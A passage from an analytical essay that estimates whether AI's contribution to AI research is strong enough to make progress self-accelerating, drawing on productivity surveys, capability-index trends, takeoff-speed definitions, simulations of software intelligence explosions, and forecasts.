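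These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, Mythos Preview would match its user overall only if about two thirds of all research decisions were weak. Both models faced the same cases, so the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence than either figure alone. With 129 cases, however, the rise is only about twice its standard error.

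The 52-fold speed-up comes from a test in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. The speedrun supports this, since Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5 per cent on code that contestants had already improved many times.

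Anthropic also gave agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. This is impressive evidence of productivity on one problem. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

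### The 15 per cent threshold

To get from productivity to feedback, we also need to know how much more capable the AI became. A fourfold uplift from a small gain in capability would imply much stronger feedback than the same uplift from a large one. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two with the condition derived earlier, under which progress sustains its own acceleration if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

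They fill it in as follows.

1. **Returns to research.** They take *r* to be 1, because efficiency and effort have grown about equally fast.
2. **Response of capability to efficiency.** They measure capability so that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies it by *e*, about 2.72. Across models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points. They assume that 1 per cent more efficiency has the same effect, so $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5.
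3. **Threshold.** The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. Each extra ECI point therefore has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.
4. **Actual gain.** Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. If AI gave no uplift then and a fourfold uplift now, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point.

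Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make researchers nearly twelve times as productive, instead of four.

In a separate note, METR calls this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows how much the result changes when only one assumption varies.

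| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% |
| The true uplift is 2 times | 4% | 15% |
| The uplift applies to labour, a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| A point of ECI takes more efficiency than assumed ($\varepsilon_{C,A}$ = 5) | 9% | 20% |
| *r* = 0.5 | 9% | 31% |
| *r* = 2 | 9% | 8% |
| Uplift was only 10% halfway through; count the last 8 points | 16% | 15% |

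Several of the assumptions make the feedback look stronger than it is. The uplift is probably exaggerated, and it covers only people's tasks, while research also depends on experiments. The figure of 6.5 comes from the effect of compute, but if the newer models in the comparison also had better algorithms, part of that effect was due to the algorithms. The figure also depends on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale. If they don't, as Gundlach's results suggest, the threshold would be higher on a fixed stock of chips.

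Other assumptions could make the feedback look weaker than it is. A METR experiment in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. If AI had a similar effect on Anthropic's staff at first, their productivity has more than quadrupled since. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points. If most of the uplift came late, as in the last row, the most recent points would already be over the threshold.

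The estimate of *r* could be too low or too high. On this calibration, feedback would already be strong enough if *r* were about 1.8, and two of the seven rates of progress compared earlier imply a higher value. But coding agents may now be making research effort grow faster than threefold a year, which would imply a lower *r* for the same rate of progress.

The fourfold uplift is for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The gain per point is smaller than 9 per cent if Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, and larger if it scores lower.

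Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ that doesn't rely on surveys. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ equals inference's share of research spending times the percentage increase in AI researchers that one ECI point is worth. Estimates from 2023 imply an increase of roughly 15 to 30 per cent. Even at 30 per cent, inference would have to take up over half of research spending for $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent no share would be large enough.

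No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. If it were 10 per cent, each point would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, well below the survey-based 9 per cent and close to the figure in the table that counts only labour. But the estimates of a point's value are old and combine studies of different tasks and models.

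### The record of capability growth

Strong feedback should eventually make capability grow faster. Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal. On the ECI, gaining the same number of points each year means steady exponential growth, so an acceleration would mean gaining more points each year than the year before.

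Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, with data up to September 2026, puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. Growth therefore sped up once and has been nearly steady since. The speed-up came ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, so that agent can't have caused it.

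The calibration gives a rough idea of what to expect without any feedback. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. With an elasticity of 6.5, the index should rise by about

$$6.5 \times (\ln 4.5 + \ln 3) \approx 17 \text{ points a year}$$

The actual rate is slightly lower, so an extra contribution from AI isn't needed to explain these data. AI may still have made one, since compute or human research may have contributed less than the formula assumes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control* notes that Anthropic's June report doesn't separate AI's own contribution to the recent gain from those of compute, data and human research. Any effect would also be delayed, because staff who became more productive in March 2026 were working on models that would come out later.

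Single models are an even weaker guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic's internal ECI scores jumped sharply with Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the model may have been larger than its predecessors, in which case the pace could fall again once compute returned to its trend. It also raises the possibility that Anthropic tunes its models more heavily to the benchmarks in its internal index.

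In September 2026 Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. That month the futurist Ramez Naam went further in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress, and he acknowledged that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

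Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that returns to research diminish, that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money, and that no acceleration was visible yet.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies a smaller shortfall than Naam's, since 0.56 would have to be multiplied by 1.8 to reach 1. But if the uplift applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research effort, the shortfall is about 5.3 times, at the lower end of Naam's range. So a disagreement about how much staff time matters would be enough to explain the difference.

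### Signs that the feedback is rising

Naam's argument that no acceleration was visible looked weaker by November 2026. Woodhouse's *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its pace could now be twice that of 2024–2025, and concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the definition in Anthropic's June report requires full autonomy, so a doubled pace doesn't meet it.

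METR also published a report on Anthropic's internal progress, which Noahpinion quotes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in that progress that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is the most direct evidence of feedback so far because it separates AI's contribution from compute's. But much of the data isn't public, and the report uses Anthropic's internal index of capability instead of Epoch AI's.

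If the internal index behaves like the public one, a doubled pace would mean that algorithmic progress is roughly 2.9 times as fast as it was without AI's help. In the formula above, better algorithms supply about 7 of the 17 points a year. Doubling the pace adds another 17, and AI's 80 per cent of that is about 13.5, which would raise the algorithmic contribution from 7 points to about 20.5. This makes the staff's fourfold estimate look less exaggerated.

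The acceleration still may not be able to sustain itself. If the pace of discovery rises in proportion to research effort (λ = 1), effort has risen 2.9-fold over at least 16 ECI points. That is at most 7 per cent a point, less than half of the threshold. If λ is 0.5, effort must have risen more than eightfold to produce the same acceleration. That is up to 13 per cent a point, which is close to the threshold. So the same acceleration could come from weak feedback or from feedback that is nearly strong enough to sustain it.

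Cunningham and colleagues had expected the feedback to strengthen. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made researchers much more productive, while the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 hardly could have. The activity figures also matter more here than they did for measuring productivity, because the spending argument implies that feedback rises in proportion to inference's share of research spending. At OpenAI, inference's share of research compute rose a hundredfold in six months. That growth can't continue for long, since the share can't exceed 100%, but it could make the feedback much stronger than its very low starting level.

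Other reports from the autumn are less specific. The Random Archivist, in *2027*, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. The newsletter also reports that an OpenAI system card in November rated a new Astra model High for AI self-improvement. That rating classifies what the model can do and doesn't measure how much faster research has become.

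The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence in collecting "low-hanging fruit". This may well explain a sudden acceleration, but under the apple-picking model the acceleration would last only if each new AI model brought enough further gains within reach.

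The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Their conclusion is compatible with METR's report, since a company can make progress faster by spending much more, with AI doing part of the extra work.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the METR report should make people expect faster progress, but worries that some are overreacting. He also asks why so many needed it, when the laboratories had been describing their internal pace for months.

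A laboratory could measure the feedback more directly with a randomised trial. Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so the laboratory could give each model to comparable research teams and see whether the teams with Opus 4.8 were 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a survey, which would be cheaper, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

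## What diminishing returns imply for takeoff

A laboratory couldn't predict the speed of a takeoff from its feedback alone, even if it had measured that feedback precisely, because progress can be very rapid for years when feedback is below the threshold, and feedback above it can take decades to have a visible effect.

The usual definition of a "fast" takeoff comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* and is based on world output rather than machine intelligence. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has ever had.

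The definition is about warning more than acceleration. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Output would reach infinity within eight years of the start, but the takeoff would still count as slow because the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. If output follows Ord's equation, a takeoff is fast only if each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, which requires an exponent above 3, while self-sustaining acceleration requires only an exponent above 1. An intelligence explosion in the strictest sense could therefore be a slow takeoff. A fast takeoff seems more likely to come from AI that improves greatly inside laboratories before the rest of the economy uses it.

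### A takeoff below the threshold

Suppose AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, and effort then goes back to growing at its old rate. Progress speeds up until the problems have become correspondingly harder. After that, efficiency grows only as fast as before, but the one-time gain keeps it at a fixed multiple of its old path. With *r* at 0.7, that multiple is $10^{0.7}$, or about 5.

The acceleration is larger if each gain in efficiency also adds to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the acceleration is temporary, and growth starts well above its old rate and then slows. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising for as long as *r* stays there.

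The temporary case is easy to underestimate. Take the Jones law with $\lambda$ = 0.7 and $\beta$ = 1, so that *r* is 0.7. Efficiency has been doubling at a steady pace because laboratories kept adding people and chips. Then AI takes over the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort rises tenfold at once and afterwards grows in proportion to *A*, which starts at 1. Compared with the old growth rate, the new one is

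$$\frac{(10A)^{0.7}}{A} \approx 5.01 \times A^{-0.3}$$

Progress is at first five times as fast as before. It slows to the old rate when $A^{0.3}$ reaches 5.01, and by then efficiency has risen about 215-fold. That is 7.8 doublings in the time that 3.8 would have taken at the old rate.

Forethought estimates that the software efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months. On that estimate, the whole episode would last just under two years, with the first doubling taking about 40 days and the eighth nearly six months. If efficiency had instead kept doubling every six months, it would have grown 14-fold over the same period.

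Growth then falls below its old rate, and after about 6.4 years the old trend would have caught up. But to last that long, the old trend would have needed research effort to reach over 300,000 times its starting level, so it probably wouldn't have lasted either. If the stock of chips kept growing as fast as research effort used to, progress would instead settle at 1/(1 − *r*) times its old rate, or 3.3 times.

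The table varies *r* and the size of the jump, with $\lambda$ still at 0.7 and chips fixed. Each entry gives the number of doublings before growth returns to its old rate, compared with the number there would have been at the old pace over the same time.

| *r* | Effort rises 3-fold | Effort rises 10-fold | Effort rises 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 instead of 1.1 | 3.3 instead of 1.6 | 6.6 instead of 2.0 |
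| 0.7 | 3.7 instead of 2.6 | 7.8 instead of 3.8 | 15.5 instead of 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 14.3 instead of 10.0 | 29.9 instead of 14.8 | 59.8 instead of 17.8 |

By the time growth returns to its old rate, a *J*-fold jump has raised efficiency by a factor of $J^{r/(1-r)}$. Raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore matters more than making the jump ten times as large. At *r* = 0.9, a tenfold jump would give a billionfold gain, though software would probably reach some other limit first.

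The size of the jump is uncertain. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all of AI research, laboratories will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. A hundred times as many researchers might raise research effort only tenfold if experiments stay scarce, but the example ignores that scarce experiments would also slow later growth. It also treats automation as instantaneous. If automation arrives over several years, the peak is lower and the gain more spread out. A first doubling in 40 days isn't realistic if training each new model takes months.

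Even a short spell above the threshold can have lasting effects, because the system keeps the capability it has gained when feedback weakens. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches human level. Human-level AI still arrives after 13 years instead of 24, and his much higher level after 25 years instead of 96. With the strongest feedback he tried, the step from human-level AI to the higher level took less than six months instead of 72 years. These figures are again only illustrative, but they show that a modest change in when human-level AI arrives can accompany a much larger change in the time from there to the higher level.

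### Simulations of a software intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, asked how much progress would fit into a short period if AI did all the research. Their simulations drew three inputs at random: the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to research, and the distance between today's software and its practical limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both better software and more compute, whereas progress in the explosion would have to come from software alone.

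Ten years of progress is a very demanding target. If algorithms have improved threefold a year and training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year, one year of progress is equivalent to a 13.5-fold gain in efficiency, three years to about 2,500-fold, and ten years to about 200-billion-fold.

Which inputs matter depends on the target, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast, $\lambda$ is 0.7, and progress reaches no limit.

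| *r* | Time to make three years' progress | Time to make ten years' progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 years | about 930 years |
| 1 | 11 months | 3 years |
| 1.4 | 5 months | 7 months |

A smaller initial speed-up lengthens every entry in proportion. With a twofold speed-up and an *r* of 1.4, three years' progress would take nearly two years, so the initial speed-up could determine whether three years' progress fits into one. The returns to research matter far more for ten years' progress, because small differences accumulate over so many doublings. That much progress would be impossible at any value of *r* if software can't become 200 billion times as efficient.

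The distance to those limits is the least certain input. One author explained in an online comment that he and his co-authors had interviewed various people, asked them to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain, and had others review the results. He called the estimates especially speculative and accepted a reader's criticism that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 20 per cent may therefore be too low. But if experiments hold research back more as the number of automated researchers grows, *r* is effectively falling during the explosion, and both probabilities may be too high.

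### The case for broad automation

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the premise that automated R&D will drive takeoff. They expect AI to transform the economy by doing ordinary work, with research playing a minor part throughout.

Their main evidence is how little growth comes from formal research. Labour productivity in the United States rose by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute about 0.4 points of that, or roughly a fifth, to private and public research and development. Investment in buildings and equipment accounted for about half. American employers also spend some 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. So for a company with an AI that can do any job, most of the money to be made is outside research.

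They add that research is hard to automate. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, and just one of the five most important, can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The rest require things like handling tissue samples, using equipment or directing long studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine.

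They accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. But they think research also needs data from experiments, and they have no good estimate of how well researchers can replace those experiments. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and they say a similar value in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. This is consistent with the formula for research effort used earlier, in which the loop would drop below the threshold after a fivefold gain if *r* were 3 and cost shares were equal.

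Their argument about value is convincing, but it doesn't settle where acceleration would begin, because a small part of the economy can speed up sharply while producing little of its output. A medical scientist's job is also a poor guide to how hard AI research is to automate, since AI research involves no tissue samples. And the order of events in 2026 looks different from the one they predicted. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code, while in a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The objection about experiments is stronger, since nobody has shown that AI research can do without them.

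Erdil and Barnett still think broad automation could raise economic growth to perhaps ten times its present rate or more. At 30 per cent a year, output would double in under three years but not within a single year, so this would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. It would also be very visible, because waves of automation would disrupt the labour market well before AI transformed science.

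### Loops through money and chips

Automated research on a fixed stock of chips leaves out most of the ways AI could speed up its own development. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help to build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are judgements, but they are consistent with the high values of *r* measured for hardware.

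Feedback loops that are each too weak to pass the threshold alone can also pass it together, as in the earlier example of software and chips. Davidson and colleagues derive the general condition for this in networks of research fields and the economy that funds them.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a version of this condition for a single AI sector, in which the strengths of three channels must add up to more than 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, capability rises in proportion to both algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and a 1 per cent rise in capability raises output by 0.3 per cent. The software loop has a strength of 0.5 because experiments hold it back. Higher output also buys more training compute, which adds 0.3. The rest of the new compute goes to experiments and to running AI researchers. If a 1 per cent rise in that compute speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, this adds 0.3 ×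 0.8. The total is

$$0.5 + 0.3 + 0.24 = 1.04$$

No channel comes close to the threshold alone, but together they pass it. The calculation assumes that compute accumulates in proportion to output, so it fails if new money can't buy new chips.

"Output" can mean one company's revenue as well as the whole economy's production. The loop through revenue already exists, and AI companies' revenue has about tripled each year. However, investors still finance most of these companies' spending, so the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn.

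Feedback can also pass between laboratories. Burtsev simulates an open group of laboratories that are each below the threshold but learn so much from each other that the group as a whole is above it. The group gets from human-level AI to his higher level in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories with stronger internal feedback but little exchange take 6.1 years. The comparison rests on parameters he chose, but it means that measuring feedback inside each company separately could miss an industry-wide acceleration.

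A takeoff that relies on chips and money would be slower, because those loops take longer to complete. Under Burtsev's limit on growth per development cycle, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 2.25 a year if the reproduction number is 1.5 and a software cycle takes six months. With the same reproduction number, the limit is about 14 per cent a year if the cycle includes three years of building a chip factory. The simulation by Davidson and colleagues that ends in a singularity takes up to six years, whereas a software explosion could take months.

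These loops are also easier to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Spending on AI also can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If each step forward costs several times as much as the last and AI doesn't raise output quickly enough to pay for it, investment must slow.

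### Research skill without wider ability

In the narrow kind of acceleration described earlier, only the skills used to improve algorithms advance rapidly. Whether broader capabilities keep up depends on what fraction of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and that fraction may shrink.

Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding a term to the feedback strength. If the strength is 1.2, research accelerates. But if every 1 per cent rise in efficiency also reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.4 per cent, the total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is below the threshold. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15 per cent, while that of broad capabilities falls by about 13 per cent.

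This could happen if progress outside research depends on data that better algorithms can't replace. An agent can test a faster training program thousands of times a day, but it may take years to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could end up solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry while progress in messier fields remains slow.

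The gap might not last, because a system that is good only at improving algorithms could discover one that learns new skills from very few examples. Broad capabilities could then catch up quickly. In Christiano's terms, this is a plausible route to a fast takeoff. World output would change little while research accelerated, then rise abruptly when the new algorithms reached the rest of the economy. If scarce data kept limiting those skills instead, the same acceleration in research might never produce a takeoff by his definition.

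A narrow acceleration could be dangerous even while world output stayed nearly flat. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a small lead in technical skill could turn into a large lead in power, and that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

Forecasters have put dates and probabilities on parts of this process, but they mean different things by acceleration.

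| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Davidson and Houlden | About 60% that a software explosion packs more than three years of progress into one, and about 20% for more than ten |
| August 2025 | METR's pilot study, experts | 20% (median) that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| August 2025 | METR's pilot study, superforecasters | 8% (median) for the same event |
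| April 2026 | Davidson and colleagues | A singularity within six years in the simulation described earlier |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark | 60% that an AI able to build its own successor autonomously exists by the end of 2028 |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, tripling the growth rate of effective compute, the event in METR's study, requires algorithmic progress to much more than triple its pace. Algorithms have been improving threefold a year, and that progress would have to become about 5.7 times as fast. The tenfold jump in research effort in the earlier example would fall just short of this even at its peak. However, the forecasters answered before the productivity reports of 2026. If Anthropic's pace of progress really has doubled, the company has already achieved a good part of the required speed-up,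 and the forecasters' 8 per cent chance now looks low.

Clark's forecast is about automation and doesn't directly cover what follows it. An AI that could build its own successor in 2028 might start an explosion, or a two-year surge like the one with *r* at 0.7. It might also cost too much to run to change the pace much. To estimate takeoff speed from his forecast, a forecaster would need to know the size of the jump in research effort and the value of *r* after it, and nobody has yet measured either in an automated laboratory.
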